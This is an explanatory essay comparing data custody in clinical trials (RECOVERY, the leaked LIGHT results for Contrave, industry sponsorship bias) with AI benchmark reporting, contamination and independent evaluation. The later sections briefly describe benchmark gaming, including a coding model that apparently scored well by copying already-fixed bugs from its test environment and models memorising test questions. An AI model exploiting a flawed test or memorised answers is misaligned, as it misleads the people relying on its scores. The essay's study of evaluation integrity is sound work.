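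Both statisticians worked at the University of Oxford, the trial's sponsor. FDA's guidance prefers a statistical group with no tie to the sponsor, but RECOVERY relied instead on firewalls inside its coordinating office. The investigators had also nominated the committee's members, who were unpaid. The interim results seem to have stayed secret, but the only evidence for that here is the committee's own account.

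The protocol required everyone else (the steering committee, the trial's staff and investigators, the patients and the funders) to stay blind to the comparison of outcomes for each treatment until 28 days after the last patient had joined that part of the trial. In practice, the investigators learned some important results sooner, on the data monitoring committee's advice or soon after recruitment closed.

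The RECOVERY investigators could manage the trial while staying blind to its interim results. By mid-May 2020 they knew that about 25% of all patients were dying within 28 days, but this figure combined the treatment groups, so it did not show whether any drug worked. They used it to calculate that they needed 2,000 patients on each treatment and 4,000 on usual care for a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths at p = 0.01.

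### When the committee thought a result was ready

RECOVERY's charter contained no numerical stopping rule and left the committee to judge whether the evidence on mortality was strong enough to affect treatment nationally and globally. This sounds dangerously loose for a group that met every two weeks, since the table of false-positive rates suggests that ten or twenty looks at the data could greatly increase the risk of a false positive.

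The committee kept the risk of a false positive from frequent meetings low by assuming that it would not recommend stopping for benefit unless deaths had fallen by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors (p-values of about 0.003 and 0.0005). Adding up the risk from each of twenty looks gives a false positive rate of less than 1% at 3.5 standard errors and about 5% at 3. The true rates are lower because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

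The committee used its discretion in handling the results for dexamethasone, a steroid. On 28 May 2020 it had data on 1,998 patients assigned to the drug. Mortality among them was 14% lower (p = 0.0098), which would have counted as a success in a single test at the 5% level. The committee waited, partly because the drug seemed to be harming patients who did not need oxygen. Releasing the result then might have meant announcing both a benefit and a harm before follow-up was complete.

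The investigators still had not seen the interim results when they closed recruitment on 8 June, having enrolled the planned 2,000 patients. They announced the result on 16 June. Dexamethasone had cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among others on oxygen, but had not reduced deaths among patients who needed neither. Because the investigators had waited, they could tell doctors which patients to treat.

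The committee faced a harder choice with tocilizumab, an arthritis drug. On 19 November 2020 a smaller trial, REMAP-CAP, issued a press release reporting a 99.75% probability that the drug was better than no immune treatment. The release was based on 303 patients and did not give the size of the benefit. By then RECOVERY had recruited 1,858 patients to its own comparison, and 438 of them had died. The committee recommended that RECOVERY continue, and repeated that recommendation in December after pooling results from all the available trials.

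The final analysis of 4,116 patients confirmed that tocilizumab worked, including in patients who were also taking dexamethasone, which had become a standard treatment. But secrecy during a trial can lead to deaths as well as prevent them, and some patients recruited after the press release went without a drug that would have helped them. Sandercock and colleagues don't say how many, and it's hard to see how anyone could have been sure at the time.

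### Why the committee refused the regulator

The UK drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), asked several times to see unblinded mortality data or to have recruitment suspended. The sharpest dispute was over hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many people then believed worked against COVID-19. As of 13 May 2020, slightly more patients had died on hydroxychloroquine than on usual care, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the committee saw no reason to stop.

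On 22 May *The Lancet* published a study of hospital records in which patients given hydroxychloroquine were 34% more likely to die. The MHRA wrote to the investigators that recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine group should stop immediately. The investigators, who didn't know their own results, asked the committee for an urgent review. Over a public holiday weekend, the MHRA asked for the unblinded mortality analysis, but the committee refused and recruitment continued.

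On 4 June the committee decided that the data had effectively ruled out even a modest benefit, and advised showing them to the investigators. The investigators closed recruitment and announced the result the next day. The researchers who had published in *The Lancet* retracted their paper at about the same time.

Sandercock and colleagues refused for two main reasons. A regulator that has followed the interim results is less objective when it later judges the final ones. And if even part of the data leaked, someone might close a treatment group too early, or people with an interest in the result might publish misleading claims based on immature figures.

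MHRA's request was understandable. It had a duty to patients and a published report of a large increase in deaths, and it did not know that the report would be retracted. The committee knew that its own data also leaned slightly towards more deaths. If MHRA had seen those data alongside the *Lancet* paper, it would have been under great pressure to stop, and the dispute over hydroxychloroquine might have lasted longer. That is a guess, but it is a better argument for secrecy than the retraction, which nobody could have counted on.

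Despite its refusals, the committee was also willing to compromise. In the autumn of 2020, another trial's monitors advised pausing recruitment of the sickest patients to an antibody treatment that RECOVERY was also testing. RECOVERY's committee reviewed its data within six days, and its chair spoke in confidence with the other committee's chair. The committee then told MHRA which outcomes it had checked and gave it the total numbers of patients and deaths across the two groups. MHRA eventually accepted this in place of the comparison between them. On other occasions the committee showed regulators unblinded figures for specific side effects, but never for the main outcome.

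The committee held two emergency meetings in its first year, both after requests from MHRA. These meetings added unscheduled looks at the data, but MHRA had not seen the results when it asked for them. An extra look is much more suspicious when the person asking already knows that the results are good.

### How LIGHT's results reached more than 100 people

Contrave combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion. The FDA had withheld approval because the combination slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, and two earlier obesity drugs had left the market after evidence of heart damage. Its maker, the small American company Orexigen, agreed to test it against a placebo in the LIGHT trial. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trial randomised 8,910 overweight or obese people at raised risk of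 heart disease.

LIGHT had two stages. After about 87 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths, roughly a quarter of the planned 378, an interim analysis would test whether Contrave might double the risk. If the analysis ruled that out, FDA could approve the drug while the trial continued in order to rule out a 40% increase. Patients could get a useful drug years earlier, and the trial would still properly test its safety. Steven Nissen, who led the trial, and Thomas Fleming, who chaired its monitoring committee, had originally proposed this kind of early approval, according to NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015).

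Under the scheme, somebody at Orexigen had to see the first results to file for approval, so Orexigen, the trial's academic leaders and the monitoring committee signed a data access plan. The plan let a small team see the results if it took no further part in the trial, and barred the company's business leaders from seeing them. FDA's guidance recommends much the same precautions for a sponsor with a compelling need to know.

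Some of the following account comes from *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (Tashima, 2018), an appeals court opinion in a lawsuit by Orexigen's shareholders. It sets out the facts as the shareholders alleged them, since no court had yet ruled on whether they were true. The committee gave Orexigen the first results in November 2013. When the trial's administrators asked who knew the results, the company listed more than 100 people with a financial interest in the study. FDA made four executives sign an agreement not to disclose the results again. At a meeting on 4 June 2014, the agency reminded two of them that such early figures were likely to change.

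On 2 July one of those two executives filed a patent application that contained the results. It was confidential at that stage.

FDA approved Contrave on 10 September 2014 but no longer trusted LIGHT to answer the second question. It said far more people had learned the results than the filing required, and it demanded a new heart-safety trial. BioCentury's *Contrave naltrexone SR/bupropion SR regulatory update* gave January 2022 as the deadline for that trial's final data. FDA still encouraged Orexigen to finish LIGHT.

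In December 2014 European regulators told Orexigen that they would consider a draft decision on the drug the following March. According to the complaint, the company then asked the US patent office to publish the application it had filed in confidence. The patent claimed a method of reducing heart risk. The office published the application on 3 March 2015, and Orexigen described the results in a filing to the US securities regulator. Orexigen's shares, which had closed at $5.79 the day before, reached $9.37 that day and closed at $7.64.

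On the same day, LIGHT's statisticians completed the planned 50% analysis, which no longer showed the apparent benefit. The trial's steering committee told Orexigen about the result on 26 March and voted unanimously to halt the trial. According to the complaint, an executive told investors on 8 May that LIGHT was continuing. Four days later, the trial's leaders announced that it was over and published the 50% results themselves. Orexigen replied that it couldn't comment because most of its managers were still blinded to the 50% data.

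### What happened to the apparent benefit

Nissen and colleagues give the running totals at three points. The columns for new events come from subtracting each total from the next.

| Analysis | Total events: placebo | Total events: Contrave | Hazard ratio | New events: placebo | New events: Contrave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 59 | 35 |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 43 | 55 |
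| End of trial (64%) | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 22 | 29 |

The hazard ratio compares event rates, so the 0.59 in the patent means the rate was 41% lower on Contrave than on placebo. In the second batch of events, the drug group did worse than the placebo group.

The subtraction could be slightly off, because doctors who review a possible heart attack can later change their minds, and hospitals can report an event too late for the analysis it belonged in. But Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015), which carries the Cleveland Clinic's statement on the termination, also gives 43 and 55 for the second batch. Reclassifying a few events would not restore the original benefit.

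Contrave's lead over placebo shrank from 24 events to 12, and then to 5. LIGHT planned O'Brien–Fleming tests for benefit or harm at 50% and 75% of its events, but at 25% it planned to test only whether the drug might double the risk. An O'Brien–Fleming design with four equally spaced looks would have required a lead of about 39 events at every look, well above the initial 24.

The first result nevertheless had a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.90, giving a p-value of about 0.013. Anyone who treated it as a single test at the 5% level would have believed it. It would even have met Pocock's threshold of 0.0158. This suggests that a custodian who expects pressure to announce early should prefer the O'Brien–Fleming rule.

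Most of Contrave's lead in the first batch came from patients who had stopped taking their pills, which was another sign of trouble. When Nissen and colleagues counted only events that occurred while patients were taking their pills or within 30 days of stopping, there were 30 on placebo and 23 on Contrave. Among patients who had stopped, 12 in the placebo group died of cardiovascular causes, compared with one in the Contrave group. More placebo patients had stopped, which explains a small part of the gap, but a drug is unlikely to protect people so well after they stop taking it.

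The second batch alone is weak evidence of harm, because a fair coin tossed 98 times gives a split at least as uneven as 43 to 55 about a quarter of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two batches. If the drug's effect was constant, the probability of a difference that large was roughly 1 in 100, though people only made this comparison because the first batch had looked so good. Nissen told NEJM that nobody could be certain whether the reversal was an early fluke wearing off or a sign of harm from long-term use.

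LIGHT could have settled that question if it had reached 378 events. The 99.7% interval for the hazard ratio was 0.57 to 1.34 at the 50% analysis and 0.65 to 1.38 at the end. Both upper limits are below 1.4, so the trial appeared to have ruled out a 40% increase in risk. Nissen and colleagues declined to claim this because the design did not allow the trial to stop early on that ground, and because so many patients had stopped taking the pills that a real difference could have disappeared. After a year, 37.5% of the Contrave group and 26.3% of the placebo group were still taking them.

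LIGHT enrolled its first patients in 2012. In Cleveland Clinic's *Controversial Study Evaluating Cardiovascular Safety Of Anti-Obesity Drug Is Inconclusive* (2016), the trial's leaders expected its replacement trial, CONVENE, to report in three to four years. According to *Mysimba*, the European Medicines Agency's 2025 review of the drug under its European name, the drug's heart safety beyond 12 months is still uncertain, and another trial should report in 2028.

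### Whether LIGHT had to stop

Nissen argued that the trial had to stop once the interim results were public. Contrave was already on sale, so patients who heard that it protected the heart could leave the trial and buy it, and doctors would hesitate to keep anyone on a placebo. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, a news report from a heart-medicine site, also gives the opposing view of Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, and Bruce Psaty, a cardiovascular researcher. They thought the trial's leaders could have published the 50% data to correct the false impression and then continued the trial.

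Their proposal has some appeal in hindsight, given how long patients have waited for an answer. But it would have meant breaking secrecy again to repair the first breach, and the trial's leaders might have faced the same demand at the 75% analysis. It also could not have repaired LIGHT's standing with FDA, which had ruled six months before the patent appeared that the trial could not be used to answer the 40% question. FDA acted because too many people with a stake in the trial knew the result, and it did not need to show that any of them had used that knowledge to change the trial.

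Sharfstein also suggested that the trial's investigators report interim results directly to FDA, bypassing the company. That would have removed the main weakness in LIGHT's plan, which gave the most sensitive result to the party with the most to gain from publishing it. Sharfstein and Psaty's editorial on the trial, quoted in AJMC's *Results and lessons from the abandoned LIGHT study*, called early approval a compromise and "not an entitlement", and warned that FDA might have to demand complete safety trials before approving such drugs. But two diabetes drugs, saxagliptin and alogliptin, had gone through the same two-stage process without a breakdown, so LIGHT is evidence that such a plan can fail, but little evidence of how often this happens.

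### The case for sharing interim results

Some people think the committee should sometimes share interim results. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane, 2017) reviewed 162 articles, guidelines, surveys and other documents on the subject. Of these, 71 opposed sharing altogether, 73 opposed it with exceptions and 18 were in favour. Those 18 are 11% of the total, although the review gives the figure as 16.8%.

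Almost 80% of this literature, 129 documents, consists of the authors' own views. Another 27 documents are guidelines, and only six are surveys. Both the near-consensus for secrecy and the case against it therefore rest mostly on opinion.

The surveys show that interim data have been kept less strictly secret than the principle requires. In one from 2001 and 2002, all 17 funders, regulators and other organisations that answered the relevant question let somebody outside the committee see interim data. Seven let everyone except the patients see the data. In a survey of ongoing trials from about the same time, 10 of 20 researchers accepted sharing interim data where necessary, many of them for safety concerns.

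Attitudes to sponsors are stricter and vary by respondents' roles. A 2011 survey asked whether the sponsor should stay blind to interim results. All 40 biostatisticians said yes, as did 78% of 152 lead investigators and 63% of 54 community members of ethics boards. The statisticians' unanimity should carry some weight because they best understand how much an interim comparison can show, but secrecy also leaves them in charge of the data.

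Borg Debono and colleagues collected eleven circumstances in which sharing might be justified, and found real examples for six. Who should receive the results differs a good deal from one to another:

- Another trial's monitoring committee might need to see a serious side effect if it is testing the same drug, as RECOVERY's experience also suggests.
- Patients in a trial might need to know about a severe risk so that they can decide whether to stay.
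- A regulator might need interim results to approve a drug early, which is what happened in LIGHT.
- The public might see limited results if a trial is about to fail for lack of recruits, or if news from a similar trial is scaring people away.
- A sponsor planning its next study might receive figures that don't compare the treatments, such as the overall rate of events.

Most of these exceptions risk letting the recipients, or people they tell, bias the rest of the trial. The first two are the most persuasive because the information goes to someone who can use it to prevent harm. The case for publicizing interim results to rescue recruitment seems much weaker, because it would use an unreliable result to persuade people to join for a benefit that might later disappear.

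A request from the funder of a heart trial prompted the review. Before paying for an extension, the funder wanted to know how likely the trial was to succeed given its results so far. The committee refused to say, because a high probability would have revealed that the drug was ahead. It instead offered a calculation showing that the completed trial would have enough statistical power to answer its original question, which was what the funder needed to know, without revealing which treatment was ahead.

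### Schedules first, and decisions before data

RECOVERY and LIGHT both scheduled their interim analyses. Similarly, under *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020), a change to a running trial counts as pre-planned only if the researchers specified it at the design stage, or at least before seeing results by treatment group. A custodian should likewise fix the date of each interim analysis, its threshold and the people who will be told the outcome before any results exist.

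The trials differed in what information left the committee. For most of RECOVERY, the committee told the investigators only to continue. They saw the hydroxychloroquine data after the committee had decided that the question was settled. In LIGHT, Orexigen received the full comparison when three-quarters of the trial remained.

Orexigen needed to know only whether the first analysis of LIGHT had ruled out a doubling of risk. With the planned 87 events, the answer would be yes for any estimated hazard ratio up to 1.31. If Orexigen had heard only "yes", it could not have known whether its drug had cut heart attacks by 41% or raised them by 30%, and would have had no result to put in a patent. The trial's investigators could have sent the interim results straight to FDA, as Sharfstein later proposed.

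The custodian of a sealed test set could follow the same order. It would agree in advance when to test a model and which scores would trigger which decisions. After testing, it would tell the developer only the decision, and release the scores once nobody could use them to choose a favorable time to stop. The same problem arises when developers test privately before submitting to a public leaderboard.

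The rule that decisions must be made before seeing the data is harder to enforce for a closed AI model than for a drug. Orexigen could not have calculated the 41% figure without the treatment codes, but a developer whose servers run the test may be able to grade its model's answers itself and estimate the model's score before the custodian announces any results.

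## Whether sponsors' own results flatter them: drug trials and AI self-reports

Orexigen's trial collapsed after the company published an early result, but companies also do well in trials whose results stay confidential until the end. Studies funded by a manufacturer favour its product more often than other studies do, even though their blinding is at least as good. AI developers likewise publish their own models' scores, and a few outsiders now rerun the tests.

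### The Cochrane review of industry sponsorship

The standard evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It includes 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers cover more than 8,000 trials. Its search ended in 2015, and Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 version in August 2026.

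| Finding in company-funded studies, compared with others | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on benefit favoured the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

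A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of studies without company funding favoured the product, about 76% of company-funded studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The four papers on harms are inconclusive.

Some individual studies found larger gaps. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 registered trials of five drug classes, in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, compared with 50% of government-sponsored trials. Among trials sponsored by non-profits, the figure was 85% if industry had contributed and 62% if it had not.

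Standard risk-of-bias ratings don't explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded and other studies in how they generated the random sequence, concealed allocation, followed up patients or selected outcomes to report, and the company-funded studies had better blinding. Reviewers use these ratings to assess how well a published trial answers the question it set. A trial can therefore get the best rating even if it compares a new drug with a placebo when doctors wanted to know whether it beats the old drug. The ratings also leave out trials that were never published.

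Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results. That claim is slightly stronger than the data support, because companies and public funders often test different treatments for different diseases. A company may also pay only for trials of drugs it already expects to work.

### Comparing trials of the same treatment

A fairer comparison uses trials from the same meta-analysis, which test similar treatments. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues pooled eight studies of this kind, with 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials, in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (2023). The overall ratio of odds ratios was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06). A ratio below 1 means that treatments looked better in the company-funded trials, but the interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

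Of the eight studies, those that considered only who funded the trial gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Those that considered whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of 12%. The difference was significant (p = 0.02), and Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned the comparison in advance. With only eight studies to divide, the finding still needs confirmation, as they acknowledge. If it holds up, a sponsor's control over a trial affects the results more than its funding does.

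A larger project, COMFIT, may settle this. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe its database of 4,936 trials in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* and give a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding, based on about a fifth of the data. More than a third of the trials did not report who funded them. In heart medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a contrary ratio of 1.01, but only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, leaving few for comparison.

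A small bias in the odds ratio can produce many more favorable results, so these ratios could account for the Cochrane figure even though they look too small. For example, if a drug's true odds ratio is 0.80, its trials might be just large enough to give a significant result 60% of the time. If sponsorship shifted the odds ratio by 5%, to 0.76, those trials would give a significant result about 78% of the time, a risk ratio of 1.30. We therefore can't tell from the pooled figures whether sponsors mostly bias their trials or mostly choose trials they are likely to win.

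### What custody of the codes would leave untouched

A drug usually looks better against a placebo than against the best existing treatment. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reviewed 157 trials published in three leading journals from 2018 to 2020. Company-funded trials were more likely to report a significant benefit and more likely to use a placebo or no comparator. A placebo is sometimes the right choice, for instance when no treatment exists, so this does not prove manipulation.

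When companies test their drugs against each other, the sponsor's drug tends to win. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* looked at head-to-head trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Among industry-sponsored trials, the odds of a significant result in favour of the test drug were about 20 times higher when its maker funded the trial. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the estimate is very imprecise, but even a fourfold increase is large. Trials with adequate blinding were less likely to favour the test drug, which is one sign that secrecy helps.

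A sponsor also chooses which outcome to measure, and may pick one that is easy to shift, such as a blood test result, over one that matters more to patients. After the trial, it can leave a bad result unpublished or publish a good one several times. The review of biologics lists all of these as likely reasons for sponsors' success, though it did not measure how much each contributes.

It is less clear how much depends on who analyses the data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.7% of the trials analysed only by industry staff and in 87.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Highly cited trials are probably more successful than most. Even so, if results favour the sponsor 87% of the time when outsiders help with the analysis, most of the sponsors'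 success must come from something other than who analyses the data.

Finally, the Cochrane review found that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies. No custodian can stop a sponsor from overstating its results in the conclusion, but readers who have the full results can discount the overstatement.

The table shows which of these practices a custodian could prevent by holding the treatment codes and interim data, and the AI equivalent of each.

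| Practice | Would custody prevent it? | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a weak comparator | No | Comparing a model with weak rivals, or with rivals' scores from other setups |
| Choosing an easy outcome | No | Choosing which benchmarks to report |
| Changing the trial after seeing who is ahead | Yes | Changing the test after seeing the score |
| Choosing the most flattering analysis | Only if analysts fix their plan before they see the codes | Choosing the prompt, tools or number of attempts that score best |
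| Leaving a bad result unpublished | No | Leaving out low scores |
| Overstating the result | No | Overstating what a score means |

Independent custody would have prevented what Orexigen did, but it would do little about most of the other practices. Sponsors' trials already conceal treatment allocation as well as other trials do, and blind better, yet their results still favor the sponsor's product more often. Someone also has to set the comparison in advance and make sure the result is published whether or not it favors the sponsor.

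Sponsors can often prevent both. As *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes, companies control most of the trials they initiate, often by contract, and some contracts have restricted what investigators may publish. In two samples of protocols from 2016, only 61% and 39%, respectively, stated the role of the sponsor and funder.

AI developers have even more freedom, because they usually choose the benchmarks, run the tests and write the report. They can leave out low scores, as some have done after private testing on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In eight, the developers reran the rival models under a single setup, while in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Only eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation.

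### Epoch's check of eight GPQA scores

Epoch AI, a research group, compared the scores reported for eight leading models of 2023 to 2025 with results from its own tests. It chose the best model it had tested from each developer. The test was GPQA Diamond, a public set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by experts and hard for anyone outside the field.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error |
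|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

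No difference was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.32. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The Mistral score should not count towards that conclusion, because Mistral had not published a score and Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

Six of the seven remaining self-reported scores were higher than Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six would be higher one time in 16, so this is at most a hint of flattery. The self-reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher, with a standard error of about 1 if Epoch's errors are independent. The data are consistent with honest reporting and also with inflation of two or three points.

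Testing the models one at a time could not have detected inflation that small. A difference had to exceed 1.96 of Epoch's standard errors to be significant, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Opus 4.1. Those standard errors are large mainly because the benchmark has only 198 questions, and another 198 might have been easier or harder. But the developers used the same questions, so this source of error affected both scores alike and mostly cancels out, and including it makes the threshold too high. The comparison also treats the developer's score as exact, which makes the threshold too low, because a model can score differently each time it takes the benchmark.

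The comparison does rule out gross exaggeration on this benchmark. GPQA Diamond leaves little room for it, since the questions are multiple choice, with four options, and the model needs no tools. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, researchers tried different prompts and sampling settings on one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Its scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the variation they saw when the prompt and settings stayed the same. A developer could still report only its highest-scoring run, or ask each question many times and submit the most common answer. Epoch found no evidence of the second practice.

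### Honest scores on questions a model has seen

An outsider who reruns a public test, as Epoch did for its comparison, can check the developer's arithmetic and settings but can't detect contamination. A model that has memorised GPQA's answers will do equally well on the developer's computers and on Epoch's.

Contamination of a public test can be widespread. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the models the company examined could reproduce details of some tasks in this well-known coding benchmark, sometimes word for word. All of them had evidently seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

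Two government evaluations from 2026 show that a developer's reported score can be accurate while the overall impression of its model is too favourable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but closer to one released eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks.

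CAISI likewise reproduced another Chinese developer's scores on GPQA and a mathematics test in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent.

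| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive, hacking puzzles (public) | 32 (estimate) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (non-public) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The Chinese models trail on the two public coding and hacking tests as well as on PortBench, so contamination may not explain the PortBench gap. The models may be better at exam questions than at long practical tasks. In that case, their reported results are flattering because the developers chose benchmarks that suit them, much as a drug company may choose an easy outcome. A sealed test would deal with contamination, but developers could still choose favourable benchmarks.

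CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results, as a trial's investigators commit to their outcomes. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, so it isn't disinterested either. Committing in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping the tests where a rival does well, though the original choice of tests could still be slanted.

### Why developers' and outsiders' scores diverge

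Scores vary more when the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. The model then depends on a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Epoch reports that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and the amount of text it lets a model process.

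A model's score can also depend on how much computing it uses. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the company had paid for. A later independent result was lower. According to a news report carried by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound. OpenAI had mentioned the heavy use of computing when it announced the score, but customers can't tell from a single percentage how the model will perform with an ordinary amount of computing.

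Outsiders can also underestimate a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI tested it without the prompt Z.ai recommends. Epoch found that companies that host open-weight models sometimes cut answers short or return nothing, and an evaluator who counts these as wrong answers will score the model too low. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and a standard one. A developer has a strong incentive to find and fix such problems before publishing a score, while an outsider may never notice them.

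Mistakes can favour the developer too. According to The Decoder, the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because its test environment apparently included later versions of the software, with the bugs already fixed. The model copied the fixes. An outside programmer found the problem only after the score had attracted attention for several days.

The broadest comparison so far suggests that developers report higher scores for their models than others do. In *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of scores, each pair containing a developer's score and someone else's for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (3.5 to 6.6). Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

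The 5-point figure should be read with caution. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model did much of the matching and that the grading scheme includes pairs with different test setups. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method. The page also presents a 0.2-point gap on GPQA Diamond as a typical example, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5. Some of the 5 points may be real flattery, and some probably arise because developers know how to get the best out of their own models. Like Epoch's comparison, this one can't detect training on test questions.

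Most scores never get an independent check. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, compiled about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where they could compare the same measure across organisations, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. They did not allow for chance variation, and the count doesn't show whose score was higher.

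It is also hard to find out why two scores differ. For 180 pairs of scores, one from the developer and one from an outsider, Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. The developers' entries gave none of these settings, and the outsiders' gave 16.6% of them on average. A custodian could agree the scaffold and budget with the developer before the test and publish them with the score. It could also run each model twice, once with the developer's preferred setup and once with a standard one.

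Even then, the custodian has to know which model it is testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the service sometimes passed their requests to a weaker model under the same name. When CAISI tested the capabilities of some American models, it used versions with such system-level safeguards switched off. The public can't get those versions, so an evaluator who wants to measure a closed model at full strength still needs the developer's help.

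## How leaked questions and repeated private testing raise AI scores

An accurately reported score can still overstate a model's ability, either because the model trained on the test questions or because the developer tested many versions privately and published only the best result. A custodian who addresses one of these problems may not address the other.

### A private copy of a public arithmetic test

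The best-known measurement of exposure used GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Top models were scoring over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some had seen the questions in training. A team at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, checked this by paying people to write GSM1k, a similar set that was kept private (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

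The writers looked at three GSM8k problems at a time and, without using language models, wrote new ones that took about as many steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8k's.

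A lower score on the new test, GSM1k, would mean little if its problems were harder than those in GSM8k. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two language models trained before GSM8k existed also did about equally well on both tests, though neither solved many problems.

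Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including Gemini, GPT and Claude, scored about the same on both tests.

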